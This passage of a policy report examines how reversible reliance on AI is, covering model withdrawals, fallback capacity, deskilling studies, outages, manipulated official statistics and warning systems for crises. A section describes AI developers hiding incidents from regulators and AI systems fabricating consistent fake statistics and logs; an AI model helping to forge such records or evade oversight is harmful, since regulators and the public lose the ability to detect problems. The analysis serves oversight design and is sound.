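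A government could still reduce the model's use, since many people run open-weight models through hosting companies that would obey an order to stop offering it. The share of use that passes through these companies is therefore worth tracking, as is the price of the cheapest hardware that can run the model. Neither measure gives warning before a release, but tests of closed models can, because open-weight models trail them by only months. If a closed model can already do something dangerous, regulators have roughly that long before an open-weight model can do it too and can't be withdrawn.

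### Users who want their model back

GPT-4o, long ChatGPT's default model, was closed, so OpenAI could withdraw it without anyone's help. It did so on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes how unhappy many users were. *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (Techzine) reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-4o a default option for all paying users, and chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat, *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*).

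These users had a replacement from the first day. OpenAI (2026) later said that some wanted more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. User resistance can therefore stop a withdrawal even when the work could continue without the system.

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. It gave 15 days' notice on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that, by OpenAI's count, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. Because the service has hundreds of millions of users, that is hundreds of thousands of people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model stayed available to software developers, so companies that had built products on it did not have to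 change anything.

The share of people who use a system every day is a rough guide to how much resistance to expect if it is withdrawn. A developer could learn more by blocking a random 1 per cent of users from a model for a week and counting how many complain, cancel or find a way around the block. Strong resistance would not prove that the model was good for them, because people may be especially attached to a model that flatters them. Critics called one version of GPT-4o sycophantic, for example.

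### Measuring fallback capacity

Fallback capacity is the people, skills, equipment and procedures an organisation could still use to do a task without its AI system. It can be measured by the share of normal output the organisation could achieve, how many hours it would need to reach that level, and how long it could sustain it.

In this invented example, a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a day. Before it adopted AI, 100 caseworkers decided ten each. Since then, a fifth of the remaining caseworkers have left each year without being replaced, and those who stay have become 10 per cent slower each year at deciding claims by hand. They now have other jobs in the office, so calling them back takes time, and they can leave those jobs only for a limited time.

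| Years since adoption | Caseworkers left | Claims each can decide per day | Share of normal output | Hours to reach it | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100% | 2 | Indefinitely |
| 1 | 80 | 9 | 72% | 8 | 6 months |
| 2 | 64 | 8.1 | 52% | 24 | 3 months |
| 3 | 51 | 7.3 | 37% | 48 | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 41 | 6.6 | 27% | 72 | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 33 | 5.9 | 19% | 120 | 2 weeks |

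None of this would appear in the office's ordinary statistics, because the office still decides 1,000 claims a day with AI. Headcount would understate the loss, because after three years the office has 51 per cent of its caseworkers but only 37 per cent of its former capacity to decide claims without AI.

If 30 per cent of claims are urgent, the office can no longer handle them by hand after about three years and eight months. Recruiting and training new caseworkers might take a year, so the office would have to start after two years and eight months, when its fallback capacity is still 42 per cent.

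Withdrawing the system permanently is harder than getting through an outage. In the third year, the office could manage a week without AI by deciding the urgent claims and postponing about 3,000 others. If it abandoned the system, its fallback would last only six weeks, long before the new caseworkers were ready.

### Do people lose the skills?

Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* that heavy reliance on AI erodes people's skills and leaves whole countries vulnerable if the systems become unavailable, and they illustrate the danger with scenarios. The best-known measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

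*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. With AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which was also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance.

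Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, told Scientific American that the findings suggest even highly skilled professionals might get worse at their jobs as they come to depend on AI. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign examinations to the periods before and after the AI was introduced. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if those centres had just had an unusually good three months. And the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

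A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 with it and 27.2 afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with AI and was 36.3 afterwards, which was no real improvement on the starting share after adjusting for differences between patients. The interval for the experienced doctors rules out a fall as large as the Polish study's central estimate, although the two studies counted different growths.

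Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have become less attentive without it, while the Norwegians had time to readjust. If so, the Polish figure is the better guide to a sudden outage and the Norwegian one to a planned withdrawal.

Other evidence for deskilling in medicine is thin. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six doctors, found that training with AI improved later performance. None of these studies shows what would happen to a workforce that had used AI for every case for ten years.

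Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A test of fallback capacity should therefore include unusual cases that require judgement, since staff may still handle routine ones well.

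### What a day without Microsoft revealed

On Thursday 12 November 2026, a Microsoft outage left many organisations without their usual software. Slashdot's *Microsoft's Global Outage May Be Worse Than Amazon's Or Crowdstrike's, Expert Says* (2026) quotes a report that the outage began around midday and affected Microsoft's email, cloud and AI services. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that it disrupted courts, hospitals and universities, and The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage exposes global reliance on core tech providers* (2026) adds banks, county sheriffs and pharmacies.

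The Greek article *Μια βλάβη στη Microsoft γύρισε τον πλανήτη δεκαετίες πίσω* (The Paper, 2026) reports that dozens of countries lost Outlook and Teams for almost 24 hours, and that people went back to fax machines, landlines and handwritten prescriptions. So some fallback capacity existed, but the article does not report how much normal work got done. The outage was also too short to show how long the old methods could have lasted.

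Better figures are available from the March 2019 cyberattack on the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro. The company ran many of its plants by hand, in some cases with the help of retired workers. Its extrusion business, which shapes aluminium into parts, was back to about half of normal output within days and reached 70 to 80 per cent after about a week. Organisations could report the same figures after every serious outage, which would take little extra work because the disruption has already happened. However, those retired workers will not be available in twenty years, so running plants by hand may become harder.

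### Why Waymo's cars could leave the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three driverless taxis run by Waymo entered a closed section of freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the department has no authority. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) adds that the company reported no collisions or injuries in the California incidents and that its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

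One regulator could act within six days because passengers could still take a slower Waymo, call a taxi with a human driver or drive themselves. This was the second pause of the year. In July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo was resuming the freeway rides it had suspended in May after similar incidents.

Waymo says its driverless cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the pause may have put passengers who switched to human-driven cars at greater risk, although that figure is not specific to freeways. In a city where most adults had never learned to drive and the taxi firms had closed, the same pause would also leave many people stranded. The number of people who still drive regularly would show whether a city was becoming this dependent on driverless cars.

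### Drills, staffing floors and old equipment

The most direct test of fallback capacity is a switch-off drill, in which an organisation works without its AI system for a set time. The Polish centres' schedule of days with and without AI worked as a permanent drill, since it kept doctors in practice and produced results that could be compared. A benefits office could run a similar drill by sending a random 5% of its claims to caseworkers.

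Results from small drills are noisy. If a doctor performed 100 colonoscopies before adopting AI and 100 unaided ones afterwards, the margin of error for the change in detection rate would be about 12 percentage points, twice the drop in the Polish study, so hospitals would have to pool their results. Managers could also inflate the results by holding a drill on a quiet day with their best staff, so an outside inspector should choose the date. An hour-long drill reveals little about how well staff would work in their sixth week without AI, but a longer one could harm patients or claimants. Hospitals could reduce this risk by testing one ward at a time.

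A staffing floor is a minimum number of trained people that an organisation must keep. Auditors can check it against the payroll, and it gives early warning because a hiring freeze shows up before the last experts retire. But people can stay on the payroll after they have lost the skill. A better floor would count only those who have recently done the work by hand. American airline pilots face a similar rule, which requires them to have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days.

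Inspectors can also test an organisation's old system by loading yesterday's records into it and processing a few real cases from start to finish. This is a better test than checking whether the organisation still has the equipment, which may no longer work with current data.

### When old skills are worth paying for

Preserving obsolete skills is often a waste of money. Telephone companies do not keep a reserve of switchboard operators and don't seem to need one. But organisations sometimes drop a skill too soon. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

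One way to judge a reserve is to compare its cost with the harm it would prevent. For the benefits office, 30 caseworkers in full practice could decide the 300 urgent claims that arrive each day. At €50,000 each, they would cost €1.5 million a year. If the chance of a six-week failure is 2 per cent a year, the reserve is worth its cost only if it prevents more than €75 million of harm per failure. About 9,000 urgent claims would arrive in those six weeks, so the delay would have to cost each claimant more than €8,300 on average. That seems too high for most late payments, though perhaps not for one that leads to an eviction. If the chance of failure were 10 per cent a year, the threshold would fall to about €1,700 per claimant.

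This calculation leaves out the value of being able to abandon a bad system permanently. It also assumes that the reserve staff do nothing else, when they could stay in practice by checking a sample of the AI's decisions. According to an expert reaction on colonoscopy published by the Science Media Centre, some people may not care about lost skills if AI helps doctors find more cancer, but a biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

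An organisation could also keep just enough experts to train the rest. If ten caseworkers remain and each can train two people in six months, the office has 30 after six months and 90 after a year. Keeping ten costs a third as much as keeping 30, but the office would have to handle the urgent claims some other way in the meantime.

A full reserve is easiest to justify where people would be harmed within hours and there would be no time to train anyone. That includes emergency dispatch, intensive care, water supply and the control of electricity grids. It may also include payments, because so many businesses would fail at once that they could not lend each other staff. Writing advertisements or product descriptions does not qualify, since a company can wait or do a worse job for a while. Colonoscopy is in between. Hospitals can postpone most examinations for a few days, but they still need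 some doctors who can find adenomas unaided. Otherwise, if the AI was missing adenomas, they might not find out until patients developed cancer years later.

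## Can the figures be trusted when those in power control them?

A hospital that no longer has doctors who can find adenomas unaided has little reason to disclose it. But the hospital holds the data, ministries count their own automated penalties, and developers log their own incidents. Honest measurement errors can go either way, but an actor who is closing off other people's options wants the figures to understate the loss, and wants this more as the options shrink. An indicator can therefore be accurate for years while nothing is wrong, then fail once options start to shrink and people need it.

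### Five ways to spoil a statistic

Publishing a false number is the crudest way to undermine the figures. A ministry can instead change a definition, for example by counting a decision as human whenever an official has opened the file. It can also stop publishing the series, dismiss the statisticians, or frighten survey respondents.

A false number may conflict with other data, and a new definition usually leaves a jump in the series. A dismissal is evidence of pressure but doesn't show whether the numbers are wrong. Intimidation of respondents is the hardest to spot, because the agency can process their answers honestly and still get the wrong result.

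Surveys can partly get around fear by hiding individual answers. Suppose researchers ask half of a ministry's staff how many of four harmless statements are true of them, and give the other half the same list plus "I would be punished for overruling the AI system". If the average count is 1.9 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 40 per cent of staff fear punishment, but nobody can tell which ones. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error would typically be about 12 percentage points.

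### Checking growth from space

*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) used satellite images of lights at night to improve estimates of economic growth. For countries with poor national accounts, it recommended giving roughly equal weight to the official figure and the growth predicted from the lights. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) adapted the method to test whether governments exaggerate their growth figures.

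The starting point is how much reported GDP normally rises when a country gets brighter. Henderson and colleagues put this at about 0.3, so 10 per cent more light goes with 3 per cent more GDP. Martinez let the number vary with the political system:

ln(GDP) = a × ln(light) + b × autocracy × ln(light) + c × autocracy + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, and the year effect removes changes that affect all of them, such as a new satellite. This leaves change within each country over time. If light and reported growth were related the same way everywhere, b would be zero. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and found that the same growth in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. The main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about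 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. After 20 years at those rates, the reported economy would be about 15 per cent too large.

A gap between light and GDP does not prove lying, so it matters when and where the gap appears. In an early version of his paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that the gap was larger in years of low growth and in the year before elections. Among countries that had once been poor enough to qualify for certain aid, it appeared only after they became too rich to qualify and no longer gained from looking poor. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that the exaggeration was mostly in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies avoided inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as trade.

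The main objection is that Martinez's method relies on changes in lights over time, which are a poor guide to economic change. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) reviews local studies in which lights explained differences between places about 50 times as well as changes over time within them. The satellites pass over at about 1.30 or 3 in the morning, long after most shops have closed. In one experiment, researchers needed a bank of 1,000-watt lamps to make a dark area visible from space, and the satellite detected the light on only half the nights. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP has been growing.

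The American example suggests an innocent explanation for part of the gap. If light becomes less connected with growth as countries get richer, and rich countries are mostly democracies, b could be positive even if nobody lied. But in an early version of his paper, Martinez found that differences in initial income did not explain the result, and lamps don't explain why the gap would widen before elections. Exaggeration therefore seems likely, but its size is less certain; Martinez's early estimate was 15 to 30 per cent in the most autocratic regimes. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) published a corrected series of lights that tracks local development better over time, so it would be worth repeating Martinez's test with it.

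Democracies, the baseline for Martinez's estimate, may also overstate growth. In a study of democracies that also used night-time lights, Chan found that overstating growth by about 1 per cent preceded a rise of 0.5 per cent in support for the government. If democracies do overstate growth, Martinez's 35 per cent measures only how much more autocracies overstate it.

### Argentina's missing inflation

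In January 2007, when inflation was a sensitive political issue, Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. Economists and provincial governments soon published inflation estimates much higher than INDEC's. The government replied that their samples were too small.

*Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) tested Argentina's official inflation figures against prices that software recorded every day on the website of the country's largest supermarket from October 2007 to March 2011. Average annual inflation was 20.14 per cent online and 8.38 per cent in the comparable official figures. Online prices more than doubled over the period, while the official index rose 35 per cent.

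Cavallo also ran the method in four other countries. In Chile it gave inflation of 3.00 per cent against an official 3.19, and in Venezuela 27.43 against 29.38, so online prices were not generally misleading. A second Argentine supermarket, goods under price controls and the government's own basket of basic foods all showed much more inflation than the official figures. Cavallo could reproduce the official index closely by taking a third of the online rate. This suggests that someone was changing the total at the end, where only a handful of people would have seen the change, rather than altering thousands of individual prices.

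The false index also did not match the government's other figures and decisions. INDEC reported higher inflation in the less familiar price index it used for GDP, because the consumer index would have implied growth of over 10 per cent for several years. In both 2011 and 2012, the government raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent. The false prices distorted poverty figures too. Cavallo estimated that 6.69 per cent of Argentines were in extreme poverty in early 2011, while the official figure was 2.5 per cent.

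The government then tried to suppress alternative estimates. It threatened economists with fines and jail, and seven provinces announced they would stop publishing their own estimates. Euromoney's *Argentine government cracks down on economic consultancies* describes a fine of 500,000 pesos ($122,000) for a firm that put inflation at around 25 per cent. Cavallo was harder to stop because he worked at MIT and collected the data remotely.

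Cavallo suspects that officials meant to hide a temporary rise and then found it increasingly hard to admit that they had lied. Repair began only after the government changed in December 2015 and INDEC suspended the index. In August 2016, the IMF (2016) reported that Argentina had revised its GDP series, had launched a new price index and intended to rebuild INDEC's staff. The IMF lifted its formal censure on 9 November 2016, almost ten years after the takeover. Argentina never restored the official figures for the missing years, so Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016), in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*, built a continuous history by joining the official figures up to 2007 to online prices after that. The court case took even longer, and Cholila Online (2025) reports that an appeal court upheld a three-year suspended sentence for the former trade secretary Guillermo Moreno,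 who could then appeal only to the Supreme Court.

A new dispute shows how an agency can mislead with accurate numbers. INDEC's index still relies on a household spending survey from 2004. INDEC had announced a modern version for February 2026, but the government postponed it until inflation had come down, and INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned. *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling* (Miller, 2026) reports that official inflation now generally agrees with independent forecasts, so this is a different problem from the earlier fraud. In September, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*, a government spokesman accepted that the method needed updating but ruled out a change because an election year was approaching.

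El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* cites a private estimate that prices would have risen 344.3 per cent since December 2023 under the new method, 15.5 percentage points more than under the old one. That difference makes the price level only about 3.6 per cent higher. The political reason for the delay in adopting the new method is more worrying than the delay's effect so far.

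### Pressure on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak employment growth for July and large downward revisions for the two previous months. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He called the numbers "rigged", a claim recorded in the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, but offered no evidence.

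There is plenty of evidence of political pressure. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that the administration has disbanded boards that advised on economic data and is removing job protections from about 50,000 federal employees. A former commissioner fears that this will extend to statisticians. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a BLS critic, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the agency, by 51 votes to 47 in August 2026.

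But no evidence has emerged that anyone falsified the data, before or after the firing. The BLS later reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation. Hours before the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, the bureau published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

The statistics also suffered for other reasons. The agency cut its sample of consumer prices and dropped about 350 producer price indexes for lack of money. A 43-day government shutdown left October 2025 without an unemployment rate, the first such gap in the agency's history. More than a third of the agency's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Doubt about the data can harm the economy even when the data are sound. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Trump fired the BLS chief last year over 'rigged' data claims*, reports four economists' estimate that the firing cost the economy $20 billion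 by making businesses uncertain and delaying investment.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Martinez's finding about trade suggests that a company's figure deserves more trust if somebody else has a record of the same thing.

| Figure | How it could mislead | Who else could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | The company counts a decision as human because a person clicked last | Customers, staff, software logs held by suppliers |
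| Incidents | Staff relabel an incident as an "anomaly" or stop looking for them | Victims, cloud hosts, insurers |
| Capability | The company reports an early version or chooses easy tests | Evaluators with access to the model |

Figures on AI use inside companies are probably the least reliable, because outsiders see so little of it. Incidents that harm outsiders are easier to verify than those that stay inside a laboratory. Companies can lawfully keep much about unreleased models secret, so a missing capability score does not by itself show deceit.

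Governments want reported growth to look high, but companies may want the same figure to look high to one audience and low to another. A developer may want investors to believe that its AI does most of the work and regulators to believe that people are firmly in charge. Comparing what it tells the two audiences could expose a false claim, just as Argentina's price index seemed inconsistent when compared with its minimum wage.

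### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

alexwlchan, in *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Campbell's law adds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor.

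Suppose a regulator fines AI developers that report more than ten serious incidents a quarter. One developer has 40, of which its engineers find and report 30. After the rule takes effect, its engineers search the logs less thoroughly, find 12 and report 8. The count is no longer a good measure of safety, as Goodhart's law predicts. The rule can also make the systems less safe, as Campbell's law describes, because engineers can't fix faults they haven't found. The true number of incidents might rise to 50 while the reported number falls by almost three-quarters. A better rule would punish companies for unreported incidents that outsiders discover.

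### Which defences work

Independent duplicates of official statistics have the best record, since one exposed Argentina's fraud while it was still going on. They work best if the people who run them live abroad or are otherwise protected from the government. They also need a source the government cannot close. Argentina's supermarket websites provided one, but they covered less than half of the country's price index. For AI, researchers could send the same test cases to a public system every week, but they cannot tell from any website whether officials are overruling an internal system.

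Physical traces are hard to fake but often imprecise. Electricity use and satellite images can show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a model or serving advertisements. Night lights would be a particularly poor guide to an AI economy, because a windowless data centre can use as much power as a city while emitting little light.

Mirror data are the two sides' separate records of the same transaction, which can be checked against each other. For example, a gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments raised suspicions of chip smuggling. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, including transit delays and goods that pass through a third country. A regulator could apply the same method to AI incidents by asking both the supplier and the customer what went wrong, but it fails if both want to conceal the incident.

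Protected tenure is of limited help if it covers only the head of the agency. The BLS commissioner is appointed for four years, but McEntarfer was dismissed anyway. In Greece, the former statistics chief Andreas Georgiou received a suspended sentence in 2017 for sending deficit figures to the EU without his board's approval, although the EU's statistics office had accepted them. It is better to protect the career staff as well and to publish enough detail for outsiders to recalculate the total. Changing only the final number, as Argentina apparently did, would then fail. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) offers some support for publishing details. It compares cities' rank by reported GDP with their rank by night lights, and finds less apparent exaggeration where social media articles give specific economic figures, though this may be because honest cities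 publish more.

Governments can also commit themselves in advance to outside bodies. In the early version of Martinez's study, the gap between autocracies and democracies did not appear among countries that had signed up to the IMF's data standard, which includes publishing a calendar of releases. Countries with something to hide may be less likely to sign up, so the standard may not fully explain this result. But a calendar makes delays visible. For example, the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) notes that INDEC had announced the release date months earlier and that the method had been ready for over a year.

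An AI developer or ministry could similarly deposit its incident logs with a foreign regulator every month. It could not then change old logs unnoticed, although they might have been false from the start. Early deposits are the most valuable because an organisation has less reason to lie before the figures look bad.

### When a series disappears

A series that suddenly stops can be a warning, but the cases above show that it is easy to misread. The American unemployment rate for October 2025 is missing because of a government shutdown, and Argentina's price index disappeared in December 2015 because honest statisticians had taken over. Budgets, new methods and obsolete subjects probably explain most discontinued series, though there seems to be no good count of how often the cause is innocent.

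Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of agencies with an embarrassing data series are under orders to hide it. Those agencies drop the series in a given year with probability 0.4, and the others with probability 0.05. If the series disappears, the chance that the agency was under orders to hide it rises from 2 to 14 per cent. That justifies asking questions, but an innocent cause is still far more likely.

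Now suppose the agency gave no notice, which happens in 80 per cent of suppressions and 10 per cent of innocent closures. The chance of suppression rises to 57 per cent. It would also help to know whether the agency still collects the raw data and whether it cut series that made the government look good. AI test scores need particular care, because developers have a good reason to drop a test once every model gets nearly full marks.

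If a ministry stops counting how many caseworkers could do their job without AI, the ministry and the public lose a warning that reversibility is shrinking, whether the count ended out of malice or to save money.

### AI as forger and detective

Argentina's fraud was crude. When farmers went on strike in March 2008 and food became scarce, the online price of basic foods jumped while the official index hardly moved. An AI system could have invented millions of individual prices that rose during the strike, matched the false total and agreed with false figures for wages and poverty. It could also fill in fake survey forms or write plausible incident logs. Fabricating a whole set of statistics used to require many people, any of whom might refuse or talk, but AI could reduce that number to a few.

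AI can help investigators too. Cavallo needed special software to follow a handful of supermarkets. AI agents could follow thousands of shops, read court files in many languages, and compare a company's statements to investors with its reports to regulators. They could also search incident logs for suspiciously similar entries.

Forgers can privately run any test that uses only the official data and revise the data until it passes. But they can't revise a foreign customer's invoices or a log that another country's regulator received last year. As AI makes forgery easier, internal consistency will become weaker evidence of honesty, and records outside the forgers' reach will become more valuable. AI can fake satellite images too, so investigators should get the originals from more than one satellite operator, preferably in different countries.

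## How well have earlier warning systems worked?

A warning system can produce mostly false alarms even when its data are reported honestly, because the events most worth warning about are rare. Political scientists, economists and ecologists have spent decades trying to forecast coups, civil wars, financial crashes and ecosystem collapses. Their methods are often good at identifying places at risk but much worse at predicting when a crisis will happen.

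### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 2 per cent of countries suffer a coup in a given year, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the countries that will have one and 80 per cent of those that won't. The table shows the results for 1,000 country-years, each one country observed for one year.

| | Coup | No coup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No alarm | 4 | 784 | 788 |
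| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 alarms are true, or about 7.5 per cent. The model is still informative, since an alarm raises the estimated risk from 2 per cent to 7.5 per cent and the absence of one lowers it to 0.5 per cent. A 7.5 per cent risk could justify an inspection, but probably not an evacuation.

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a coup-forecasting model, because a forecaster who never predicts a coup will be right 98 per cent of the time. The rate of false alarms matters much more. For half of its alarms to be correct, the model would have to reduce false alarms from 20 per cent of country-years without a coup to 1.6 per cent, while still catching 80 per cent of coups.

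### Forecasting state failure

The best-known model of this kind comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counted 141 episodes of civil war, mass killing, state collapse or sudden loss of democracy between 1955 and 2003. Episodes began in 1.9 per cent of country-years, close to the rate in the example above.

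"A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability" (2010) compares each country that had an episode of instability, where data were usable, with three stable countries from the same region in the same year, two years before the instability began. The final model uses four of the many predictors tested: the type of regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The riskiest regimes were partial democracies in which rival factions treated politics as winner-take-all. Other things equal, their odds of instability were more than 30 times those of full autocracies. More complicated models, including neural networks, did not do substantially better.

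The model correctly classified just over 80 per cent of both unstable and stable cases. Among the tenth of cases with the highest estimated risk, 87 per cent became unstable two years later. But a quarter of the cases in these samples were countries about to become unstable, compared with about one in fifty in the real world.

Goldstone and colleagues then imagined an analyst forecasting each year from 1995 to 2004 using only data from earlier years. Flagging the riskiest fifth of countries each year would have produced 251 alarms. Instability followed 18 of them (7.2 per cent), and the model missed only three of the 21 episodes of instability.

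Of the 251 alarms, 233 were false, but even a perfect ranking would have produced 230 false alarms because there were only 21 episodes. Flagging only the riskiest tenth would have caught 14 episodes, and about 11 per cent of the alarms would have been true.

The test was also easier than a real forecast. The imaginary analyst recalculated each predictor's weight from past data, but Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003, which covers most of the test period. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later found that the model's predictive power had peaked in those same years, 1995 to 2004, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which began in autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

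The model was still about 75 per cent accurate with data four years old instead of two. Its accuracy fell so little that it was probably detecting lasting weaknesses, such as poverty and divided politics, and missing the events that set off a crisis.

A warning system also needs a clear starting date for each crisis. Goldstone and colleagues usually counted a loss of democracy only if a country fell at least six points on the 21-point Polity scale within three years. A country that lost one point a year for a decade could end up almost as undemocratic without ever being counted. Gradual dependence on AI would pose the same problem.

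### Coups and armed conflict

CoupCast, which Curtis Bell started at the foundation One Earth Future, made monthly forecasts of coups instead of yearly forecasts of general instability. *Predicting Regime Change* describes how it combined two kinds of statistical model, using data on economic conditions, election dates, past coups, and leaders' ages and military backgrounds. CoupCast had only about 600 coups and coup attempts to learn from.

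CoupCast had some successes. According to The Conversation's *Mali celebrates after president's ouster but there are few good coups* (2020), CoupCast had ranked Mali by April 2020 among the countries most likely to have a coup that year, and soldiers overthrew the president in August. Reyna and Ben Hammou's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* reports that CoupCast ranked Mali second in the world for coup risk in May 2022, when the government said it had foiled another attempt. Observers doubted the attempt had happened, so it isn't clear whether this counts as a correct forecast.

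CoupCast's monthly updates did not always improve its timing. Its risk estimate for Mali rose around October 2021 and February 2022, probably because it gave weight to scheduled elections, but the soldiers who ran the country had already cancelled both. An AI indicator tied to contract renewal dates could be wrong in the same way if customers could no longer realistically refuse to renew.

Another coup model shows that a model can score well even when most of its alarms are false. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* gives test results for 2010 to 2019, when coup attempts occurred in 1.2 per cent of country-years. Given one country-year with an attempt and one without, the model rated the one with the attempt as riskier 81 per cent of the time. But averaged over stricter and looser alarm thresholds, only about 4.7 per cent of its alarms were true, which is four times better than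 guessing but means that about 19 in 20 were false.

In the 2017 forecasts described in Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Burundi ranked highest, with only a 12 per cent chance of a coup attempt. The forecasters explained that ten countries with a 10 per cent risk each should produce one attempt on average. Such a forecast can be right even if nothing happens in nine of the ten.

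Results look better over longer periods and when coups are more common. In *Political Fragility* (2024), Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues at the IMF trained a model on data up to 2019 and tested it on the next three years. Ten countries had coups in that time, and all but Myanmar were among the 25 with the highest estimated risk. So nine of the 25 warnings (36 per cent) came true within three years, though the wave of coups in Africa's Sahel region made the test period unusually favourable. The model again relied more on lasting weaknesses than on recent shocks. Cebotari and colleagues did not try to predict triggers, such as the dismissal of the head of Niger's presidential guard, which reportedly led to the 2023 coup there.

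ViEWS, a system run from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has published monthly forecasts of armed conflict since July 2018, up to 36 months ahead. *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2021) compared the first 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts were about as accurate as earlier tests had suggested, and they were less accurate further ahead. This comparison is better evidence than a test on old data, because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit events that had not yet happened.

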